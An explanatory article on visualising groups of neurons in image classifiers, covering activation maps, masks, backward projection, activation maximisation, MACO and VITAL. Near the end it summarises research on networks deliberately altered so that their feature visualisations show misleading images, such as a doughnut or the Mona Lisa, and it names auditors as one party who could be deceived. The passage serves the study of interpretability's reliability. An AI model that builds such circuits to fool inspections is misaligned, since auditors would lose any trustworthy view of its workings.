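# Visualising groups of neurons selected on a network's activation maps

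## Activation maps and the ways to cut them into groups

An image-recognition network is a program that has learned from example pictures to turn the pixels of a photograph into an answer, such as the label "Labrador retriever". It computes many layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. One approach is to study them in groups. An analyst or an automatic rule picks out numbers that seem to act together, often by marking a region on a map of where some detector was active, and then produces an image of what the whole group responds to.

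### How a layer produces its activations

The smallest component of a network is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, which the neuron passes on, is its activation. The function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is 0.

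A convolutional layer repeats this calculation across the image. It contains a number of filters, each a small block of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the previous layer's output, computes the weighted sum, applies ReLU, moves the filter along and does the same again with the same weights. One filter thus yields a two-dimensional grid of activations, its activation map, where high numbers mark the places at which the filter's pattern occurred. Stacking the maps of all the filters gives the activation tensor, a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth. If $B$ is the tensor of the previous layer, and the filter moves one step at a time, the entry at row $x$, column $y$ and depth $c$ is

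$$A_{x,y,c}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c+\sum_{i,j,k}W^{(c)}_{i,j,k}\,B_{x+i,\,y+j,\,k}\Big),$$

where $W^{(c)}$ holds the weights of filter $c$, $b_c$ is a constant, $i$ and $j$ run over the filter's window and $k$ runs over the depth of $B$.

Researchers use different names for the parts of this block. As Feucht and Bau point out, some use "neuron" for a whole filter with its map, while others call that a channel and use "neuron" for one entry of the map. The narrower usage suits the study of groups because it has a name for every entry. In this usage, a neuron is a single $A_{x,y,c}$, a channel is one learned detector applied everywhere in the layer, and a position is one cell of the grid with the activations of all channels there. The "neurons" in many papers are channels in this sense, and "unit" can refer to either.

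*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the layer sizes of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that appears throughout this literature, sometimes as InceptionV1. For one image, three of its middle layers each have 14 × 14 = 196 positions and 512 channels, which makes 196 × 512 = 100,352 neurons per layer. In the first of the three, each 3-by-3 filter takes 96 channels as input and so has 3 × 3 × 96 = 864 weights, which all 196 neurons of its channel share. Because they share weights, it makes sense to treat a channel as one detector.

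### The part of the image behind each neuron

Laid over a photograph 224 pixels wide, one cell of a 14-by-14 map covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The neuron in that cell depends on a good deal more. Its receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect it, and the field grows with every layer, because each filter gathers from a window of neurons that gathered from windows of their own. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network of $L$ layers:

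$$r_0=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i.$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$, and the stride $s_i$ is how many positions the window in layer $i$ moves at a time. Two layers with 3-wide windows and a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2, they give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels.

By the formula, neurons in GoogLeNet's first 512-channel layer have receptive fields 171 pixels wide if they are computed with 5-by-5 filters, the widest path into the layer, and 107 pixels wide if they are computed with 1-by-1 filters. Neighbouring neurons sit only 16 pixels apart, so they share most of their input. In deeper networks the field can cover the whole image. Araujo and colleagues compute 212 pixels for the final map of VGG-16, another widely used classifier, and well over a thousand for many later networks.

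These figures overstate the reach somewhat. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A patch of high activation on a map is therefore a decent guide to where the relevant content is centred, but the patch's outline is a poor guide to where that content ends in the photograph.

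### The same grid in a vision transformer

Vision transformers produce a similar block of numbers in a different way. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels wide, giving $N = HW/P^2$ patches, and turned each patch into a list of numbers called a patch embedding. Each list is also called a token, because the network treats patches the way a language model treats its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel patches, $N$ is 196, again a grid of 14 by 14. In their smallest model, each token holds 768 numbers. The layers alternate between self-attention, which mixes information among all tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately.

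An analyst recovers activation maps by putting each token back where its patch came from. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) describes this step and leaves out the extra "class" token, which belongs to no patch. Researchers who look for neurons in these models usually use the wider middle layer of the MLP. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025), for example, defines neurons as the outputs of the MLP's first linear layer. In the model with 768 numbers per token, this layer has 3,072 channels, and the tensor for one image has 602,112 entries.

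A neuron's position is a weaker guide to what part of the image it represents in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, since self-attention can carry information from any patch to any other in a single layer. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) reports that neurons on background patches also carried information about the object in the picture, though less than neurons on the object itself. The maps are still usable. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that single channels produce maps that roughly segment the image, and that the spatial information survives until the last layer, after which every patch holds the same content. An analyst therefore has to mark regions before that point.

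### Four cuts, and what each one loses

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article by Chris Olah and six colleagues, treats the activation tensor as a cube that can be sliced in several ways. Slicing it into single neurons, the finest division, loses no information but produces 100,352 separate items for one photograph of a dog, too many for anyone to read.

Cutting by position gives 196 groups of 512 neurons, each containing all those in one cell of the map. On the dog's head, detectors for ears, fur and snouts may all be active in the same cell, and this cut doesn't separate them. It also splits any object that spans several cells.

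Cutting by channel gives 512 groups of 196 neurons. This separates the ear detector from the fur detector, but it loses location, at least when the analyst reduces each channel to a single total. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the example of a Labrador to argue that knowing a floppy-ear detector contributed to the label is much more interesting when combined with where the detector was active. Several hundred channels are also too many to show a user at once. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, counts over 5,000 channels across nine layers of the same network.

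The remaining option is a free group, which combines the two cuts. It might contain the ear and fur channels at the six positions that cover the head. Olah and his co-authors observed that many channels and positions have highly correlated activations and argued that treating these as one unit is most useful. A handful of such groups can summarise a layer, though the summary still discards detail. The shape of the tensor determines the groups in the other cuts, but someone has to choose free groups, either by hand or by a rule such as matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of activations with a few recurring patterns.

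### Masks

A mask is a common notation for all these selections. It is an array $M$ of the same shape as the activation tensor, and its entries mark which neurons belong to the group. In a binary mask every entry is 0 or 1. In a weighted mask the entries can take other values, so that some neurons count for more than others, or count negatively. The activation of the group as a whole is then the weighted sum

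$$g_M=\sum_{x,y,c}M_{x,y,c}\,A_{x,y,c}.$$

For the layer of 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, the binary masks look like this:

| Selection | Entries of the mask that are 1 | Neurons in a group | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one entry | 1 | 100,352 |
| Position | all channels at one $(x,y)$ | 512 | 196 |
| Channel | all positions for one $c$ | 196 | 512 |
| Free group | any set of entries | 1 to 100,352 | $2^{100{,}352}-1$ |

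The number in the last cell has more than 30,000 digits, so no search can go through all free groups. Every method in this field therefore proposes a few of them.

Many proposed masks have the form $M_{x,y,c}=S_{x,y}\,d_c$, where $S$ is a map of positions and $d$ is a list of channel weights. For example, marking a region of nine positions and choosing 20 channels gives a mask of 180 neurons. The list $d$ on its own is a direction, a weighted combination of channels that an analyst can apply at every position as a single detector. Other masks come from thresholding an activation map, which keeps the cells above some value. An analyst may then split those cells into connected components, which are patches of touching cells.

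The split into $S$ and $d$ also shows which groups can be reused on other images. The positions that cover a dog's ear in one photograph can cover sky in another, so a mask that lists positions works for only one image. A list of channels can be reused, and so can a rule such as "all cells where channel 12 exceeds 3", which yields a new mask for each image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses single-image groups and warns that reusing them on another image would not be effective. An analyst who reuses a group is making a prediction about images nobody has looked at yet, and that prediction can fail, whereas a group fitted to one image isn't tested this way unless someone devises a further test.

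### Why single units are not enough

This work is needed because many channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is channel 55 in layer 4e of GoogLeNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that no subtle shared property explains this, because images optimised to activate the channel contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts similar findings by Dreyer and colleagues in the classifier ResNet50, where one unit responds to lipstick and wild boars and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

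Later layers may be more polysemantic. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored the channels of two layers, and the median channel in the deeper layer was more polysemantic than three quarters of the channels in the shallower one. Making a network bigger helps only some channels. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared OpenCLIP image models of increasing size. As the models grew, channels with a close counterpart in an independently trained model became more coherent, and the others became less so. The study used a language model to rate each channel's coherence from its top 20 images, so the trend is more reliable than any single rating.

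A group of channels can indicate what the network has detected more precisely than a single channel can. Suppose one channel responds to cats and cars and another to cars and boats. High activation in both at the same place suggests a car, which couldn't be inferred from either channel alone.

The other reason to study groups is that several units can share one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network tracks. *Learned Features* cites a count of 95 dog channels in VGG, under a fairly lenient criterion for a match, so a picture of any one of them shows only a small part of how the network detects dogs. In GoogLeNet, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found a car channel whose signal the next layer spreads over several channels that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has channels, which works here as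 long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Anyone who inspected that next layer one channel at a time would find dog detectors that also respond to cars, and might miss the car feature altogether.

Units can also become polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which this happened even though the network had room to give every feature its own direction. The random starting weights had put several features on the same unit, and training left them there. An analyst who finds a polysemantic unit therefore knows that it is poorly suited to being interpreted alone, but not which other units to group it with.

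### Two questions for the evidence

Neurons being active together in one photograph is weak evidence that they belong together in the network, since a picture of a dog will activate detectors for fur, ears and grass whether or not any later layer combines them. Even a high correlation over many images can be misleading. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which could rise and fall together while detecting different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, sets a stricter standard for any claimed feature: raising or suppressing its activation should change the model's behaviour associated with the feature's concept.

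The simplest way to show what a group of neurons responds to is to collect photographs that activate it strongly, and *Learned Features* describes how this can go wrong. If the photographs all contain a dog and a tennis ball, the viewer cannot tell whether the group responds to the dog, the ball or both. Artificially optimised images avoid that confusion but are often hard to read, and according to the chapter they can create an illusion of understanding.

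An image of a group of neurons can be faithful even if the network does not use the group as a unit. If an analyst draws a box around half a dog and half a lawn, for example, the image may faithfully show fur and grass. Conversely, a set of channels that later layers do use together may yield an image that no one can interpret or that suggests the wrong concept.

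## How a selected group is turned into an image

A mask marks which neurons belong to a group but doesn't show what the group responds to. To visualise that, analysts trace the selected activations back to the pixels that produced them, compute a new image that strongly activates the group, or collect pieces of real photographs that strongly activate it. These methods can give quite different pictures of the same group.

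### Tracing activations back to the pixels

Backward projection starts from one photograph and shows which parts of it produced the selected activations. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a deconvolutional network, which runs the operations of a trained classifier in reverse order. They fed a photograph to the classifier and recorded the activations of every layer. In the layer under study, they set every activation to zero except the one they were examining, then passed that one down through the layers below.

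Moving down through each layer takes three operations. The first, unpooling, reverses max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the largest value in each small window of an activation map. The other values are lost, but Zeiler and Fergus had recorded the position of each maximum and put each value back there. Next they set negative values to zero, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. Then they applied the classifier's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the neurons in the layer below that fed into it. Repeating these operations down to the pixels gives an image.

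For a group, the analyst keeps every activation that the mask marks instead of only one. Because of the rectification, the result is not simply the sum of the members' separate pictures. Suppose one member sends a value of 3 down to some neuron and another sends −2. The neuron passes on 1 when the two are projected together, but a total of 3 (3 and 0) when they are projected separately.

The recorded maxima belong to one photograph, so the projection looks like a fragment of that photograph, with the parts that contributed most standing out. To see more than one case, Zeiler and Fergus took a channel's nine strongest activations across the validation photographs of ImageNet, the large labelled collection on which researchers train most of these classifiers. They projected each one separately and printed the original patches alongside. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed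 to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also tests whether its projections point to the right place. It slides a grey square over a photograph and measures the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that responds most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The activation falls sharply when the square covers the region shown in the projection. The paper illustrates this with only three photographs, but the test measures the network's behaviour rather than how convincing the projection looks.

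Guided backpropagation changes one rule in this procedure. A deconvolutional network passes down every positive value, even through a neuron that was inactive on the photograph. Ordinary backpropagation, the method for computing gradients, passes values of either sign but only through neurons that were active. Guided backpropagation passes a value only if it is positive and the neuron was active. If a value of 2 arrives at a neuron that was inactive on the photograph, the deconvolutional network passes on 2 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) say in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* that this change improves the visualisations.

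### Optimising an image from noise

Activation maximisation doesn't need a photograph. The analyst starts from random noise, computes how the group's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels in the direction that raises it. If $g(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit or group on image $x$, the update that Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use is

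$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Training a network works in much the same way, except that training changes the weights and this procedure changes the image. The climb finds a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, so a different starting point can lead to a different picture.

Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps for every picture. More steps do not always improve the image. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) studied a small network that distinguishes two kinds of white blood cell. Their images looked blown out and lost detail after too many steps, although deeper layers needed more steps than early ones.

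Unconstrained gradient ascent usually produces noise that strongly activates the group but is meaningless to a viewer. Zhu and Cangelosi trace this to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components, meaning patterns that alternate over very short distances. Networks are sensitive to such patterns, while photographs consist mostly of more gradual changes in colour and brightness. Webb and colleagues also attribute checkerboard patterns to the way gradients pass back through convolutional layers, and less regular patterns to max pooling.

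Most of the craft therefore lies in regularisers, which keep the search away from such images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\; g(x)-\lambda R(x).$$

Here $R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. One choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, which may be what the group responds to. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it smooths only areas of similar colour.

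Another approach is to change how the search moves. Olah and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation problems with standard solutions often limit the quality of these pictures. Fel and colleagues describe that work's solution, which is to adjust the image's Fourier spectrum instead of its pixels. The spectrum is a list of wave patterns, from broad to fine, that add up to the image. The image is $x=\mathcal F^{-1}(z\odot w)$, where $z$ is the spectrum, $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns a spectrum back into pixels and $w$ is a set of factors that amplify the low frequencies. Each step then changes broad shapes more readily than fine grain, though fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently favours it.

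Before each step, analysts usually shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random, so that the search favours patterns that still activate the group after such a change. This removes noise that depends on exact pixel alignment. According to Fel and colleagues, Olah and his co-authors needed at least a dozen such transformations for networks like VGG.

Some researchers use a much stronger constraint, searching only among images that a separate generative model can produce. The results look realistic, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can then tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Webb and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since the generator might just supply realistic detail. The objection seems hard to dismiss for groups, because when the picture shows a whole dog, the group may respond to dogs or just to fur,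 with the generator filling in the rest.

Even a well-regularised image contains material that hardly affects the unit. Webb and colleagues found this material using a method they call activation filtering. They fed the finished image back into the network, enlarged the target channel's activation map to the size of the image, and used the map to set the brightness of each part of the image. Then they ran the filtered image through the network again. If the channel's activation map stayed about the same, the filter had removed only irrelevant material. An analyst could apply the same check to a group using its combined activation map.

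### Collecting and averaging real patches

The most direct way to show what a group responds to is to run many photographs through the network and rank them by the group's activation. The analyst then crops out the part of each top photograph that lies within the receptive field. A grid of such crops is often the whole visualisation. Rafegas and colleagues instead merged the crops for each unit into a single picture, a weighted average:

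$$\mathrm{NF}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_jI_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{a_j}{a_{\max}}.$$

$I_j$ is the $j$-th crop, $a_j$ is the unit's activation on it and $a_{\max}$ is the unit's highest activation on any image. They used at most 100 crops per unit and left out any whose activation was below 70% of $a_{\max}$, so every weight lies between 0.7 and 1. In their network, a version of VGG, the crops grow from 7 pixels wide in the first layer to 139 in the fifth.

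If the crops resemble each other, the average shows a recognisable shape, such as a dog's face. If they differ, the average is blurred, which reveals that they differ but hides what they contain. An average for the GoogLeNet channel that responds to cat faces and car fronts would probably show neither, while the separate crops would show both. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that units with blurred averages belong to a distributed code, in which many neurons together represent an object. If they are right, averaging works worst for the units that most need to be studied in groups.

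Zhu and Cangelosi argue against relying on real images at all. A dataset may not contain what a unit responds to most strongly, and the top images may not form a coherent summary. But real patches have one clear advantage over optimised images, because their activations come from the kind of input the network normally handles.

### Combining the group's activations into one score

Whether an analyst ranks photographs or optimises an image, the group needs a single score. Let $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ be the activations of its members on an image, and let $d=(d_1,\dots,d_n)$ be the weights of a direction. Four possible scores are

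$$\text{sum}=\sum_i a_i,\qquad \text{dot product}=\sum_i d_ia_i,$$

$$\text{cosine similarity}=\frac{\sum_i d_ia_i}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert},\qquad \text{geometric mean}=\Big(\prod_i a_i\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of the list of activations, the square root of the sum of their squares. The geometric mean applies only if no activation is negative.

The choice can determine which image represents the group. Suppose image A gives two units the activations (10, 0), image B gives them (4, 4), and $d=(1,1)$.

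| Score | Image A (10, 0) | Image B (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 |
| Dot product with (1, 1) | 10 | 8 |
| Cosine similarity with (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4 |

The sum ranks image A above image B as a representation of the group, although one of the two units does not activate on A. An image chosen this way can show what a single unit responds to, even though the caption presents it as representing the group. Optimisation has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because the search can build the image around whichever unit is easiest to activate.

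The sum is the dot product with all weights equal to 1. Other weights can change the ranking (with $d=(1,2)$, A scores 10 and B scores 12), but a strong activation in one member can still make up for silence in another. Webb and colleagues used weighted sums of channels to draw a picture for each cluster of similar cell images. They gave channel $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{p_i-q_i}{s_i}\right).$$

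Here $p_i$ is the median of the channel's activations on images in the cluster, while $q_i$ and $s_i$ are the median and standard deviation of its activations on all images. The weight vector was then scaled to length 1. Channels that are unusually active in the cluster get the largest weights, and those that are no more active than usual get a weight of zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation also corrects for some channels producing much larger numbers than others. If the first unit in the example can reach 100 and the second only 5, dividing by these maxima turns A into (0.1, 0) and B into (0.04, 0.8), so even the plain sum is now larger for B.

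Cosine similarity measures whether the activations are in the right proportions but ignores their strength, so an image with activations (0.1, 0.1) scores 1, the same as B. Multiplying the cosine by the dot product accounts for strength and gives about 7.1 for A and 8 for B. The analyst also has to decide which channels to include in $\lVert a\rVert$. If a third channel outside the group has an activation of 4 on image B, including it lowers B's cosine from 1 to 0.82. When $\lVert a\rVert$ includes every channel in the layer, a high score means that the group is active and little else in the layer is.

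The geometric mean is the strictest test of joint activity, because one inactive member brings it to zero. NeurFlow, a method for analysing groups of neurons, also uses a geometric mean in its scoring. This strictness can make optimisation difficult. If a member is inactive on the starting noise, small changes to the image may leave the score at zero, so there is no gradient to follow. Starting from a real patch that activates every member avoids the problem.

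A high geometric mean on an optimised image shows only that one image can activate all the members. An optimiser can achieve that for two unrelated channels, for example by drawing a cat's face next to a car. The top real patches can help to show whether the members are ever active together on photographs.

### Fixed positions and free positions

The analyst must also decide whether the image should keep the layout of the original selection. If the mask lists particular cells, the optimiser can change only the pixels in those cells' receptive fields. The arrangement of the cells then affects the image, so ear channels in the upper cells and snout channels in the lower ones tend to produce an ear above a snout. Fixed positions suit a region marked in one photograph.

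For a reusable list of channels, it makes more sense to let the pattern appear anywhere. Webb and colleagues did this by maximising the sum of a channel's activations over the whole map, and Zhu and Cangelosi did the equivalent for a vision transformer by combining one channel's activations over all tokens. Every extra copy of the pattern adds to the sum, so the image can fill up with repeated eyes or wheels. This repetition is therefore no evidence that the channel responds to many eyes or wheels at once. Scoring only the highest activation on the map removes the reward for extra copies.

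With several channels, free positions raise a further problem. Take a map with two cells and two channels:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Geometric mean in each cell | Channel totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image C | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Image D | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

The channels are active in different places in image C and in the same place in image D, but a score built from the channel totals cannot distinguish them. If the analyst suspects that the channels jointly detect one thing, the score has to combine the channels at each cell before summing over the cells. Otherwise the picture may show two separate features side by side, and the viewer cannot tell whether the group's response depends on both occurring together.

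### Fixing the strength of each frequency

The regularised methods worked on GoogLeNet and VGG but gave poor pictures for later networks. To find the cause, Fel and colleagues optimised images for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and compared their average spectrum with that of ImageNet photographs. The optimised images had far more energy at high frequencies than the photographs. The researchers did not find this excess in older networks such as VGG.

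Their method of 2023, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), removes the excess by construction. Each wave in a spectrum has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. In symbols, $z=re^{i\varphi}$. Fel and colleagues set the magnitudes $r$ to their average over natural images and optimise only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb E_{\tau}\big[g\big(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\big].$$

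The average $\mathbb E_\tau$ runs over random crops and added noise, the only two transformations the method needs. Psychophysics experiments had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase, so fixing the magnitudes should make the image only slightly harder to recognise. Fixing them also halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune $\lambda$.

MACO also produces a transparency map from the gradients it already computes while optimising the image. The software averages these gradients at each pixel, then fades out the areas where they stayed small, so that mainly the parts that affected the score remain visible.

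MACO's constraint applies to the whole image, so it does not prevent a motif from repeating across it. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared the methods on newer architectures and found MACO's class images highly repetitive and hard to interpret.

### Matching the features of real images

VITAL (Görgün et al., ICCV 2025) adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising an activation.

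The procedure begins with reference images. For a unit in the middle of the network, these are the patches, each from a different photograph, on which the unit's average activation is highest. For each channel in the chosen layers, VITAL sorts the activations that the generated image produces across the map, sorts those from the references, and compares them rank by rank. If $z_{(i)}$ and $z'_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values in a map with $P$ positions, the loss for one channel is

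$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(z_{(i)}-z'_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

With several references, VITAL averages their sorted lists first.

A small example shows why this discourages repetition. Suppose a channel for eyes has the activations (1, 9, 7, 8) at four positions of the generated image, so there seem to be three eyes. On the reference patch the values are (0, 7, 2, 1), which suggests one. Sorted, the lists are (1, 7, 8, 9) and (0, 1, 2, 7), and the loss is (1 + 36 + 36 + 4)/4 = 19.25. Most of the loss comes from the two extra eyes, so the optimisation lowers their activations from 7 and 8 towards 1 and 2, and lowers the strongest only from 9 towards 7. A method that maximises the sum would push all four up.

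Matching all the activations would also copy the background. If many of the reference patches for a bird's-beak unit contain grass, the grass channels would count as much as the beak channels. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target unit before comparing the distributions. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target's activation back through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that contributed. In an example from Görgün and colleagues, one channel was active on an animal's ears and another on the background, but only the ear channel was relevant to the ear detector under study.

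To visualise a direction, the analyst changes only the start of the relevance calculation, using the direction's weights instead of a single unit. A neuron's relevance then reflects its contribution to the whole weighted group. Making an image for an inner unit takes two to three minutes.

VITAL did much better than earlier methods on the benchmark used by Görgün and colleagues. When they fed images generated for ResNet50's classes back into the network, it gave the intended label for 99.9% of VITAL's images and 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, picked the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's images and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. People also rated VITAL's images as easier to interpret. The recognition tests used whole classes, where everybody knows what the image should show, so they provide little evidence about images of arbitrary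 groups of neurons.

The method is also biased towards realism because it copies statistics from real patches. If all the patches for a group show a dog with a ball, and the ball contributes to the group's activation in each, the picture will contain traces of both. If the analyst ranked the patches by a plain sum, the reference patches may represent only one member of the group. The loss compares sorted lists, so it discards position within each map. This may be one reason VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, although Görgün and colleagues report the same difficulty for all the methods they tried.

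### Can optimised images be trusted?

Methods that maximise an activation rely on the assumption that whatever activates a unit most strongly in an artificial image is also what the unit detects in photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) challenges this assumption with altered networks, a test on ordinary networks and a mathematical argument.

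They began by building networks in which it fails. In one of them, a unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. The circuit contains the network's existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D, and a small added classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for optimised images. With $k$ a very large number, the wiring amounts to

$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C.$$

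On a photograph, $E=1$, so B is zero and A equals the feather unit. During optimisation, $E=0$, so C is zero and A equals the doughnut unit. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet such a circuit. This shuffled all the visualisations but reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

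A second construction needs no classifier. Optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so the researchers added filters to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive up to the highest activation they had observed on natural images. Above that level, the added filters activate and determine the optimised image. All 512 channels of one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

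Geirhos and colleagues describe these circuits, which nobody would expect to arise by accident, as a proof of concept. They then tested whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. Two photographs of cats should activate similar units throughout the network, since both contain paws and fur, and a good optimised image of the cat unit should do the same. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for photographs of the same class, which gives the highest similarity one can hope for, and for photographs of different classes, which gives a baseline. They then measured the similarity between optimised images and photographs on this scale. In unaltered networks, the optimised images activated largely different paths from the photographs. They concluded that these images do not explain how networks process photographs.

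The mathematical argument concerns how much anyone can learn about a function from its extremes. It assumes that the viewer receives the exact images with the highest and lowest activation and their activation values, all of which real optimisation only approximates. From these alone, the viewer must predict the unit's activation on any input. A method counts as reliable only if it works for every function of the type in question.

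Under these conditions, a viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error, whether the function is unrestricted, a neural network, a trained neural network, or one that only rises as its inputs rise. For most of these types, the viewer cannot be sure whether the function's value at a new input is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. They do find guarantees for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input. For functions that change slowly at a known rate, they find a guarantee only for which extreme is closer.

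Two functions of a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 illustrate the proof. The first rises slowly from 0 to 0.01 at $x=0.99$, then steeply to 1. The second rises steeply from 0 to 0.99 at $x=0.01$, then slowly to 1. Both have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so their "visualisations" are identical. But at $x=0.5$ the first is about 0.005 and the second about 0.995, so any single guess at the value there must be wrong by nearly half the range for at least one of them.

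The altered networks require someone with access to the model and a reason to deceive, such as a company facing an audit, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that this may rarely be plausible. The theorems rule out a guarantee for the worst case, but a trained network that someone wants to study may behave far better than the worst function of its type. In practice, analysts also have more than two images to work from. Geirhos and colleagues still regard the pictures as useful for exploring a network, and suggest designing networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable. They have some preliminary support for this from GoogLeNet, where people found units easier to interpret when the first steps of the optimisation ran in a straighter line (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the path and interpretability). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was weaker and no longer statistically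 significant.

The similarity check is harder to answer because it concerns unaltered networks. One possible reply is that an optimised image should differ from a photograph, since a picture of fur alone ought to activate fewer channels than a photograph of a dog on a lawn. This reply is stronger for groups in the middle layers than for the class units in Geirhos and colleagues' example, where the picture is supposed to represent the whole cat. The reply could explain why some activations are missing, but not why unrelated channels become active.

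VITAL can be read as another reply, since its loss directly rewards activations like those of photographs. In a two-dimensional map of ResNet50's late-layer activations for five dog breeds, Görgün and colleagues found VITAL's images in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while the images from Fourier-based optimisation collapsed onto a single point far from any photograph. This addresses the symptom Geirhos and colleagues measured, but because VITAL optimises for this similarity, the result is weaker evidence than it would be for a method that doesn't. A deceptive network could presumably also include a classifier trained to recognise VITAL's images.

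The objection applies least to showing real patches. In the altered GoogLeNet, the patches that most strongly activate unit A correctly show feathers, and the similarity check does not apply because the patches are photographs. The theorems' warning about extremes still applies, because the nine strongest patches show only the top of a group's range of activations. They would look the same for a group that responds only to perfect feathers and for one that responds to anything vaguely feathery. Adding patches with middling and low activations helps tell such groups apart and takes little extra work. Someone who can alter the network could also make a unit respond to a few chosen photographs.

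Backward projection also starts from a photograph, but the fooling circuit could still affect it. Unit B is silent on a photograph of feathers, yet a deconvolutional network would pass a positive value down through it to the doughnut unit. Guided backpropagation would block that value because it lets nothing through silent neurons. However, Geirhos and colleagues class guided backpropagation as a saliency method, and note that many such methods have failed simple sanity checks.

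## Selecting by hand: case studies of single images

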